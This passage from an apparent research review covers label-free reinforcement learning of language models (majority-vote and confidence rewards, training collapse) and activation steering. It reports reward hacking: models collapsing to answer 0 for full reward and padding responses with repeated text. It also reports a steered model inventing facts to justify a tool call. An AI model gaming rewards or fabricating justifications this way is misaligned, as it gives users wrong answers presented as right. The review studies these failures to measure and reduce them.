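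The model may still be able to work out the right answer when this happens. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and the other correctly derives the maximum speed of a wheel. Both then give 0 as the final answer and receive the full reward.

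The theorem doesn't describe this kind of failure. It predicts that the model keeps its first majority answer to each problem, right or wrong. In a collapse, the model abandons those answers, including the right ones, for an answer unrelated to the problem.

### How other rewards fail

The five rewards failed in different ways in He and colleagues' comparison, which again used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and tuned each method separately.

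Accuracy fell most slowly when the reward was majority vote or self-certainty, and it did not collapse within one pass through the data. Majority vote scores only final answers, so changing how the model writes the rest of its response does not directly raise the reward. Self-certainty was the most stable reward across settings, but it improved accuracy the least.

Sequence probability favours short responses, as it does in power sampling. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. The model became confident and wrote responses too short to solve the problems.

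**Repetition.** The entropy rewards are averaged over tokens, which removes this advantage for short responses, but adding predictable text can raise the average. Suppose a response has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, for an average log-probability of −0.22. Repeating a phrase for another 50 tokens at 0.99 each raises the average to −0.12. The models learned to pad their responses with repeated text.

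These failures come from the particular formulas as well as from confidence in general. He and colleagues suggest that adjusting sequence probability for length would reduce the first problem, but the averaged rewards show that this can introduce a different one.

### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues trained separately on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds, with eight responses per round and average log-probability as the reward. The greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems.

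Whether an answer flipped seemed to depend on the response with the highest reward. On the two problems that training corrected, this response was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong. On the problem that got worse, it alternated between right and wrong. Someone without the solutions could see which response had the highest reward but couldn't tell which pattern applied.

### Why wrong votes can still help

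Training sometimes improves accuracy even when the majority vote is wrong. Zuo and colleagues offer one explanation, the "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly receives a reward of 0 because it differs from the wrong label. Suppose the true answer is 5 and ten responses include three 7s, one 5 and six other numbers. The vote makes 7 the label, but the six other numbers still correctly receive 0. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, its majority vote was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The responses were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of them.

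However, a high share of correct rewards can be misleading. In this example, only the 7s receive a positive reward, so the update favours a wrong answer and discourages the right one. The zero rewards correctly given to other wrong answers reduce those errors but do not identify the right answer.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute the improvement to the combined effect of all the problems in a batch. Each problem contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the weights, and the update adds these gradients together. In tests on Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so the other problems in the batch largely determine how the model's answer changes.

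The effect of wrong labels then depends on whether their errors add up. Suppose a batch has 256 problems and wrong labels on 64 of them, each causing an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about √64 = 8. If the correct gradients for all 256 problems share a component of 0.15, those components add up to about 38. Larger batches widen this gap, because the sum of unrelated errors grows with the square root of the batch size, while the sum of the shared components grows in proportion to it. If the errors also share a direction, their sum grows in proportion to batch size too, and a larger batch doesn't help.

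Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the update that each reward would produce on the same set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The last column gives each update's estimated cosine with the update from true answers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Cosine with the true update |
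|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, with rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, with rewards flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, with more rewards flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | does not apply | 0.90 |

The two middle rows with 20.4% wrong rewards differ only in the pattern of the errors. Self-certainty does worse because it favours confident responses on every problem, so its errors share a direction. Similarly, in the earlier self-training results, scattered wrong labels did less damage than wrong labels with a shared cause.

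The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with majority-vote rewards and tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, nearly all of them absent from the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. Training corrected 13 of these, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change. It also made 4.4% of the initially correct majority answers wrong.

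Cancellation explains less about He and colleagues' most surprising result, in which training on 32 problems with wrong majority answers raised scores on other benchmarks. They chose problems on which at least 40% of 64 samples agreed on a wrong answer. During training, one or two of the majority votes were right in a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. These few correct labels provided little signal to outweigh the errors. The model may instead have learned something that helps on any problem, such as how to finish a response properly. A control run with random rewards would help show whether the votes mattered.

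### Small training sets

He and colleagues trained the same model on sets of 32, 128, 512 and up to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and those on 512 always did. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable and improved accuracy on AIME 2024 as well.

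They suggest that a small set leads the model to memorize particular answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The difference is in the direction this explanation predicts, but it seems small for such different outcomes.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism that may also contribute. Once all responses to a problem agree, they receive the same reward, so the update favors none of them over the others. With 30 problems, the model soon reaches this point on all of them and training nearly stops. With a large set, the model keeps encountering problems on which its responses disagree, so training keeps pushing it toward agreement until it learns to give the same answer to every problem.

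A stable run can still entrench errors. In the experiment with 32 wrong majority answers, agreement approached 100% while the accuracy of the votes stayed at zero, so the model ended up giving the same wrong answers to its training problems almost every time. Small training sets protect the model's other abilities better than they protect its answers to the training problems, which are the answers the user wants in TTRL.

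### The model collapse step

Models differ in how long they can train this way before failing. On DAPO-17k, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. Another 1.5B Qwen model, already trained on worked examples from the strong reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run. He et al. propose using the time to failure to choose a starting model for ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

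The model collapse step is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are correct. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which measures how much more often a model solves a problem in 256 attempts than in one.

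The test also takes little compute. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps each, 662 in total. The researchers estimate that this took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with true answers.

The test proposed by He and colleagues requires an answer key for the training problems, although they say it needs no true answers, because it checks whether fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Someone without an answer key would need a substitute, such as a sudden jump in agreement, and would have to show that it predicts the gains equally well. Seven models and a benchmark of 30 problems are also a small basis for a general measure. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable longer than the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, which is hard to explain if a later collapse always means a better starting model.

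### Self-verification on Countdown puzzles

He and colleagues also tested a reward based on the model checking its own answers. In a Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 37 from 3, 5 and 8. Finding 5 × 8 − 3 takes some search, but confirming that it equals 37 and uses each number once is easy. After writing a solution, the model received a second prompt to check it, and the model's verdict became the reward.

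The researchers trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. Both reached higher accuracy when the reward was self-verification than when it was the average log-probability. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model found solutions that its own check wrongly accepted. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

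The result depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%.

He and colleagues count self-verification among external rewards, but it is only partly external. The puzzle has clear rules for a correct solution, but the model being trained still judges whether a solution follows them, so the verdict can share the model's mistakes. A short program could check every solution exactly. The experiment shows that a reward tied to an easier task can work better than one based on confidence, on a type of problem where solutions are unusually easy to check.

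### Optimistic and sceptical readings

Zuo and colleagues see TTRL as a step toward models that keep learning from unlabelled data. As the model improves, its votes give it more accurate labels. Shafayat and colleagues think the changing labels make training unstable. When they fixed the labels in advance, using the original model's votes, training was more stable and reached comparable accuracy.

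The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than their interpretations. Zuo and colleagues trained on small benchmarks and made only 10 passes through the largest, MATH-500. Shafayat and colleagues saw the worst collapse in long training on more than 17,000 problems. Both groups therefore found gains under conditions where He and colleagues would expect them.

The evidence on fixed labels is less consistent. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as votes by the current model but produced much less of the correct update. However, they measured individual updates, whereas Shafayat and colleagues compared whole runs.

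Findings also differ on whether training corrects more answers than it damages. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that more went from right to wrong than the model truly learned to solve. Once the vote had settled on a wrong answer, the damage was permanent. Wilson and colleagues found many more corrections than new errors, but on problems outside the training set and after only 20 steps. When training revisits a small set of problems, a wrong vote affects the same problem repeatedly, so errors have less chance to cancel out.

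Even in Wilson and colleagues' favourable case, training with true answers produced a better model than majority-vote training. After 20 steps, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single responses to MATH-500 by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from true answers. But it raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 responses by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from true answers. Majority-vote training mostly made single responses more like the vote, while true answers also improved the vote.

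*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the sampling noise in a vote. When there are two possible answers, the chance that the vote misses the model's most likely answer is at most e^(−2mg²), where m is the number of samples and g is how far the right answer's probability is from one half.

Their method updates the model more cautiously on problems where the samples disagree. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly accepts a majority answer as a positive label only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. Both methods address weak majorities, but a wrong answer with 90% agreement would pass either check. Wang and colleagues note that such an error generally can't be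 identified without outside information.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed collapse by training only on the third of the DAPO problems where the model's answers agreed most. Over three passes, the model became about as accurate as when it was trained on the full set with true answers. This worked because agreement was a good sign of correctness on those problems, but it left out the harder ones, where new labels would be most useful.

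### Evidence from larger models

The largest model in these experiments is the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that Zuo and colleagues trained in 2025. The models listed in the 2026 studies by He and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The effect of model size is unclear. Zuo and colleagues argue that TTRL benefits from scale because larger models produce more accurate votes. In their tests, the average gain was 14.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.7 for Qwen2.5-32B. He and colleagues found that larger models collapsed sooner in both model families they compared, and they suggest that greater capacity makes a model more sensitive to wrong rewards. Both could be true, since a larger model may gain more at first and still collapse sooner. The 32-billion-parameter result comes from short training on small benchmarks, so it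 doesn't show how long the model would stay stable on thousands of problems.

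## Activation steering that draws on the model's own state

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs, without changing its weights. The usual method adds a fixed vector built from labelled examples. Some newer methods instead set the direction or strength of the change using the model's own confidence, judgment or current activations. These methods need fewer labels, but they can strengthen a misreading, much as entropy minimization can when it updates a model's weights.

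### Steering with a fixed vector

A common method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested on 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour. To make a model more honest, for example, a developer would follow these steps:

1. Collect questions that each have one honest and one dishonest answer, such as "Yes" and "No" to "Is the sky often blue?"
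2. Run the model on each question with each answer attached, and record the activations at the answer token in one layer.
3. Subtract the activations for the dishonest answer from those for the honest one, and average the differences over all the questions. The result is the steering vector, s.
4. While the model answers new questions, add λs to the activations in the same layer, where λ sets the strength.

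The vector is the same for every input. Its direction reflects which answers a person judged honest, information that the model's confidence does not supply.

### Self-derived steering and a toy model

Some steering methods take their direction or strength from the model's current state, its confidence, or its judgment of its own answers. These methods can be described as self-derived, though that isn't an established term and their designs differ considerably.

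A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the risk. Suppose one direction in the activations separates two readings of a prompt, with the correct reading on the positive side, and the model starts at −0.2, slightly on the wrong side.

- A self-amplifying method multiplies this component by 1.5 at each of four layers. The result is −0.2 × 1.5⁴, or about −1.0.
- A fixed vector adds +0.3 once. The result is +0.1, which is on the right side.

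If these numbers were the log-odds of the right reading, amplification would lower the probability of that reading from 45% to 27%, and the fixed vector would raise it to 52%. Like power sharpening with two answers, amplification makes the more likely reading even more likely.

The fixed vector has limits too. It would leave a misreading at −0.4 on the wrong side, and it helps only when the positive side is right. For example, a vector that pushes "queen" toward the chess piece would correct some misreadings in prompts about chess but introduce others in prompts about monarchs.

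In practice, self-derived methods can reverse an answer, because one change affects many tokens or many problems at once. Whether they reverse more wrong answers than right ones depends on how closely their signal correlates with correctness.

### Vectors trained to lower entropy

Kang, Shi and Chen (2025), in *Model Whisper*, add 20 trainable vectors before the input's word embeddings and keep the model's weights frozen. The model writes responses to unlabelled test problems, and training adjusts the vectors to lower the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. After 20 passes through the problems, the system uses the same vectors for the whole test set.

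The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | MATH500, before → after | Average over all tests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (four tests) | 51.0 → 74.4 | 30.8 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode (six tests) | 51.8 → 60.2 | 38.4 → 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (four tests) | 50.6 → 49.4 | 26.1 → 26.6 |

Like other forms of entropy minimization, the method relies on confident answers being right more often, and the Llama results suggest that this link is more useful in some models than in others. The figures are averages, so we can't tell from them exactly how many right answers became wrong. On MATH500, the Llama model's score fell by 1.2 points on 500 problems, so at least six right answers became wrong.

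Much of the gain on Qwen models seems to come from something many problems share. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, vectors trained on all of MATH500 raised accuracy from 39.4% to 68.4%, but vectors trained separately for each problem raised it only to 43.4%. Vectors trained on MATH500 also worked on other tests. With the 7B model, they scored 26.5% on Minerva Math, compared with 22.8% for vectors trained on that test. Part of the gain may come from helping the model finish its answers in the expected form, which also explained some of the Qwen2.5-Math models' gains from reinforcement learning.

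Kang and colleagues argue that frozen weights protect the model from becoming confidently wrong. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose and then levelled off, without the later decline seen when entropy minimization changes the weights. But on Llama, the learning rate used for Qwen made the entropy collapse within the first few steps, and they had to cut the rate 200-fold. So freezing the weights doesn't prevent collapse, but it makes the damage easy to undo, because removing the vectors restores the original model.

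### Contrasts from the model's own judgments

A model can also supply the pairs of examples that a steering method learns from. In *Self-Improving Model Steering* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a judge sorts them into better and worse. The method then learns to shift the model's activations away from those of the worse responses and toward those of the better ones. The steered model writes the next round of responses, and the process repeats.

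The main experiments use PairRM, a separate preference model, as the judge, although Zhu and colleagues describe the method as free of external supervision. The steered model ranks its own responses only in a variant called prompt ranking. In that variant, a bad judgment can affect the steering and, through it, the responses the model judges next.

The two kinds of judge gave similar results on Llama 3 8B. The main measure was how often GPT-4o preferred the steered model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. This win rate rose from 2.9% to a peak of 20.4% after five rounds when the model ranked its own responses, and to a peak of 20.5% after four rounds in the best version with PairRM. After that, it levelled off or fell slightly.

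After one round of the standard method, the win rate rose from 2.9% to 11.9% with the length adjustment, but only from 3.4% to 4.0% without it. These scores measure which answer GPT-4o prefers, and it could prefer a fluent answer that misreads the question. The main results are averages over prompts and don't include a count of responses that got worse.

### Attention to the reasoning as a sign of certainty

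In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a sign of certainty that is more closely linked to correctness. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and attention weights measure how strongly each answer token draws on each part of that working. In correct solutions, attention usually moved forward through the working as the answer progressed and often returned to key steps, a pattern the researchers call benign self-reading.

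Three people checked 200 solutions that one model wrote to school mathematics problems. Of the 162 solutions that they agreed had the pattern, 159 were correct. Of the 35 that they agreed lacked it, 12 were correct.

To build steering vectors, the researchers score how well each solution fits the pattern. They keep the highest-scoring 80% of correct solutions and the lowest-scoring 80% of incorrect ones, then subtract the incorrect group's average activations from the correct group's. The correctness labels therefore determine the direction, and the model's attention only helps select the examples. Part of the score also relies on other language models, such as GPT-5, to mark good and bad reasoning steps.

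On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 85.8% without steering, 86.7% with ordinary CAA and 88.1% with CAA on the selected examples. Some of the advantage over ordinary CAA may come from a larger pool of solutions. When Chen and colleagues selected examples from the same pool as ordinary CAA, the result was about the same or slightly better.

The model's accuracy rose, and its average confidence rose from 82.8% to 84.1%. The comparison does not separate confidence on right and wrong answers, so the model could have become more confident in some of its errors.

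### Steering only where the model hesitates

*Hesitation Has a Geometry* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes Hyperbolic Entropy Steering (HEST), the closest of these methods to the toy model. The model's entropy determines both when HEST steers and in which direction.

The researchers first train a probe, a small network that reads the model's activations. The probe maps each activation to a point in a curved space, arranged so that low-entropy states lie closer to a chosen point on its edge. It learns from the model's own solutions to 100 problems, without being told which solutions are correct. During generation, the method then works as follows:

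1. It computes the entropy of the next-token prediction. If this is below a threshold, it changes nothing. For the main test model, the threshold is 1 nat, the entropy of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens.
2. If the entropy is above the threshold, it finds the current activation's position in the probe's space and moves it a fixed distance toward the confident side.
3. It looks for a change to the activation that would produce this move, applies it and recomputes the next-token prediction.

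On the full MATH test of 5,000 problems, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 76.8%. The method corrected 134 answers and made 86 correct ones wrong, so 39% of the changes in correctness were harmful. A difference this large between the two counts would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0015).

Zhang and colleagues also compared HEST with changes of similar size in other directions, made at the same kind of high-entropy tokens. The table covers three models on two tests.

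| Direction of the change | Average change in accuracy (points) | Answers corrected | Answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEST | +0.64 | 93 | 64 |
| Random (average of three runs) | −0.07 | 75 | 78 |
| Same probe design in an uncurved space | −0.21 | 73 | 85 |
| Fixed low-entropy vector | −0.22 | 80 | 89 |
| HEST reversed | −0.53 | 69 | 91 |

Even a random change corrected dozens of answers, so a list of corrected examples is weak evidence that a steering method works. HEST corrected somewhat more answers than the random changes and made fewer correct answers wrong. The reversed version did worst, which suggests that increasing the model's confidence usually moved it toward the right answer on these mathematics problems.

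The advantage is small and depends on which tokens are steered. In a test with one model, a step at high-entropy tokens raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while similar steps at every token lowered it by 0.2. The researchers used 500 labelled problems to choose the step length for each model and test. The labels could not determine the step's direction, and results for the four lengths tried differed by at most eight correct answers.

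### Steering as a change of prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to estimate when further context can overturn a steered reading. They treat steering as a change in the model's prior belief, meaning its belief before it sees any examples, and they treat examples in the prompt as evidence. With N examples and a steering strength of m, the log-odds of a concept are

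log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the starting log-odds, a measures how strongly the vector acts, and γ measures how strongly examples count. The exponent contains α because each extra example usually adds less than the one before. The concept becomes more likely than its alternative when the total passes zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose the right reading starts at −4, a and γ are both 1, and α is 0.5. Without steering, N* is 4², or 16 examples. Steering by +2, toward the right reading, lowers N* to 2², or 4, while steering by −2, toward the wrong reading, raises it to 6², or 36.

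Under this formula, consistent evidence eventually outweighs any fixed vector, because the evidence term keeps growing while the steering term stays the same. But the prompt may be too short to contain enough evidence, or it may be ambiguous and contain no clues to resolve the ambiguity.

The researchers tested fixed vectors, but the same arithmetic suggests how self-amplification might behave. If the log-odds of the right reading start at −1, one example is enough to bring them to zero. A method that multiplies the log-odds by 5 before any evidence arrives would lower them to −5, and reaching zero would then take 25 examples. If the method instead multiplies the total after the evidence arrives, one example is still enough, because multiplying zero gives zero. Early amplification would therefore be harder to reverse than late amplification.

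The experiments used yes/no questions about traits such as narcissism, with up to 128 examples that all pointed toward the trait. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, and 0.97 with the crossing points. The study also included two other models of similar size.

The formula holds only for moderate steering, since very strong vectors have irregular effects. Steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini. The experiments did not cover correcting a misread word, which may differ from adopting a personality trait.

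### Inputs that move the wrong way

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over many questions. The formula gives every input the same shift for a given vector, but the actual shift can differ greatly between inputs. When Braun and colleagues applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat, the model shifted away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 sets of questions.

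These figures count any shift in the difference between the two answers' logits, so the model's answer to many of the affected questions may not have changed. The average effect across all the sets was still positive.

Changing the format of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, and none clearly outperformed the others, even though vectors from different formats often pointed in quite different directions.

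Two measurements on the training examples did help predict how well steering would work:

- **Agreement between examples.** For each question, the difference between the activations for the two answers points in some direction. Steering worked better when these directions were similar. If they differ widely, their average may describe few of the individual questions.
- **Separation of the two groups.** Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the steering vector.

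A developer can check both before steering, but needs labelled pairs to do so. The checks predict how steerable a set of questions is as a whole, but do not identify which new inputs will move the wrong way. The evidence comes from one older model and multiple-choice questions.

### A model's earlier answers steer its later ones

A model's own answers can have an effect similar to steering, since they remain in context for later questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested this in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how this changed the log-odds of its second answer.

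The inserted answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the small Qwen3-0.6B. The inserted answer did not depend on what the model would have said, so a wrong answer could influence later ones in the same way as a right one.

Armstrong looked for the cause inside the network by subtracting the activations after "No" from those after "Yes". The differences for many questions shared one direction. Setting the activations' component along that direction to a typical value left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while doing the same with a random direction left at least 75%.

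Whether one "Yes" makes another more likely depends on the prompt. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the second answer moved the same way as the first in 12% of pairs when the prompt described an opinion survey, and in 81% with an ordinary assistant prompt. Instruction tuning also changed how models responded to the direction. A fixed step toward "Yes" made a later "Yes" less likely for 0 to 21% of questions in three base models, and for 14 to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions. The same internal change can thus push answers in opposite directions, which may help explain why ordinary steering is unreliable.

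At first, removing the direction badly damaged some models. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 15 times its original value. Leaving the first token of the input unchanged limited the increase to 10% in that model and to at most 1.3% in the other 18 instruction-tuned models.

Removing the direction also changed some models' answers to single questions, with no earlier answer in the conversation. Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60% of its original answers and Qwen3-4B kept 66%, although 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90%. Armstrong suggests that the direction partly carries a general tendency to say yes or no. The study measured influence, not accuracy, so it does not establish whether removing the direction corrects more answers than it harms. Removing the direction would also remove useful influence, since a correct first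 answer can help with the next question.

### Decisions that form before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested how far reasoning models had settled on a decision before they wrote any reasoning. The decision was whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one.

A simple classifier could predict the decision from activations recorded before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Its predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and then recovered. More than 80% of the initial predictions matched those at the end.

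To test whether this signal affects the outcome, the researchers averaged the model's activations before reasoning in cases where it later called a tool, and subtracted the average from cases where it didn't. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. The labels were the model's own decisions, so the vector strengthened its tendency to call or not call a tool, whether or not a call was correct.

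At full strength, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true/false task reversed none. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first. On one benchmark, steering toward a tool call reversed 62% of its decisions with reasoning and 29% without.

The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", Qwen3-4B originally explained that it had no way to play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume at 100 and set it there. Two language models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on the category in 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on this benchmark. In 53 of those cases, they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, values or intentions to support the call.

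The researchers took the vector from activations before the reasoning but applied it throughout the response. The experiment therefore shows that continued steering can change a decision despite the reasoning, but not that brief early steering would do the same. They also counted changed decisions whether or not the original decision was right.

### Recovery while steering continues

A steered model sometimes returns to the question on its own. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday or technical subjects while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing body positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering was still active.

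Such recoveries were rare. The model explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all responses. Four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a gradual return to the topic.

When the same model was given the beginnings of off-topic responses without steering, it restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the response. In the matching test with steering, it restarted only 2 to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the response. The visible text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes recovery harder. This fits the idea that context can act as evidence against a steered belief.

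It is also a reason to expect the model to recover less often from a plausible misreading. Text about body positions clearly doesn't answer a question about probability, but a picture description that mistakes a chess queen for a monarch could stay fluent and on topic, with no sign of an error. The experiments did not test steering toward wrong but plausible answers.

A few relevant words in the context don't fully explain why the model's text improved after a restart. In a separate test, McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of continuations written under steering. The average was 8.7 without helpful text before them and 30.4 after a relevant passage from an unsteered response. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. The wording of the correction may provide stronger context than an ordinary passage, or the model may have some internal means of counteracting the vector.

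Zeroing 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not reduce it. These features therefore explain only part of the behaviour.

Instructing the model to stop and get back on track when it went off-topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The model restarted more often, but about the same share of restarts improved the response. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also increased restarts without raising their success rate.

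## Measurements that tell a corrected error from a reinforced one

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. An intervention corrects 50 of its 300 errors and makes 20 right answers wrong, so accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. The model's average confidence in the 250 uncorrected errors rises from 0.55 to 0.90.

Suppose a person checks every answer with a confidence below 0.7 and corrects any mistakes. Before the intervention, 240 of the 300 errors might fall below that threshold, so the checker misses 60. Afterwards, perhaps only 25 of the 250 unfixed errors fall below it, so the checker misses at least 225. The model alone has become more accurate, but the accuracy of the model and checker together has dropped from 94% to at best 77.5%.

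The accuracy score shows none of this. It doesn't even show how many answers changed, since an intervention that corrected 230 answers and broke 200 would produce the same gain. Four measurements give a fuller picture:

- The change in the verdict and confidence on each question separates corrections, new errors and entrenched errors.
- The link between confidence and correctness before the intervention indicates whether sharpening is likely to help on these inputs.
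- A control that keeps the form of the intervention but removes its supposed information helps show where a gain comes from.
- The rate at which pooled samples or models make the same errors limits what a vote can correct.

### Changes in individual answers

Comparing verdicts before and after an intervention sorts the questions into four groups: right both times, corrected, newly wrong, and wrong both times. Entrenchment appears in the last group as a rise in confidence in the same wrong answer.

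McNemar's test checks whether corrections outnumber new errors by more than chance would explain. With b corrections and c new errors, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). For 50 corrections and 20 new errors, it is 12.9, which chance alone would reach or exceed about once in 3,000 trials. For 230 corrections and 200 new errors, it is 2.1, which chance alone would reach or exceed about once in seven. If the model samples its answers at random, some verdicts will change without any intervention, so the comparison needs several samples per question.

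In majority-vote training, average accuracy can rise even as the model gets worse at many problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, while the model got worse at 53.8% of the problems and newly learned to solve 0.2%. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8%.

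Reports of such counts should include the size of each change. If the Llama model had lost 10 points on each declining problem, it would have had to gain about 30 points on each of the others to reach the reported average.

The same work proposes a warning sign that needs no labels, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. This share fell before accuracy did. It also falls when a model settles on right answers, though, so a drop can show that a model has committed to an answer but not whether the answer is right.

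### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8 are right. To measure this, researchers usually sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

AUC measures ranking, which is separate from calibration. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its AUC is only 0.5. A model with the same accuracy that gives its right answers 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.98 has an AUC of 1, but its calibration error is about 0.29.

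The difference matters for the person checking answers in the first example. In a choice between two answers, raising the probabilities to a power increases the model's confidence but keeps the questions in the same order when ranked by confidence. The checker could then catch the same errors by raising the threshold. If the intervention has instead made the model as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, no threshold will separate them.

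Both measures compare answers to different questions, whereas sharpening selects among answers to the same question. A model that is confident on easy questions and unsure on hard ones gets a good AUC even if it ranks a wrong answer first on every hard question. Predicting the effect of sharpening therefore also requires comparing right and wrong answers to each question, as Tomihari and Sato's covariance formula does.

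### Confidence signals inside the model

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured calibration and ranking for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 7,227 trivia questions. Confidence based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens had a calibration error of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.76. Confidence the model stated in words had a calibration error of 0.13 and an AUC of 0.74, so it was better calibrated and ranked answers about equally well.

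The model then saw its own answer, judged whether it was correct and answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The reported McNemar statistic implies roughly 300 corrections and 40 new errors. When checking itself, the model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

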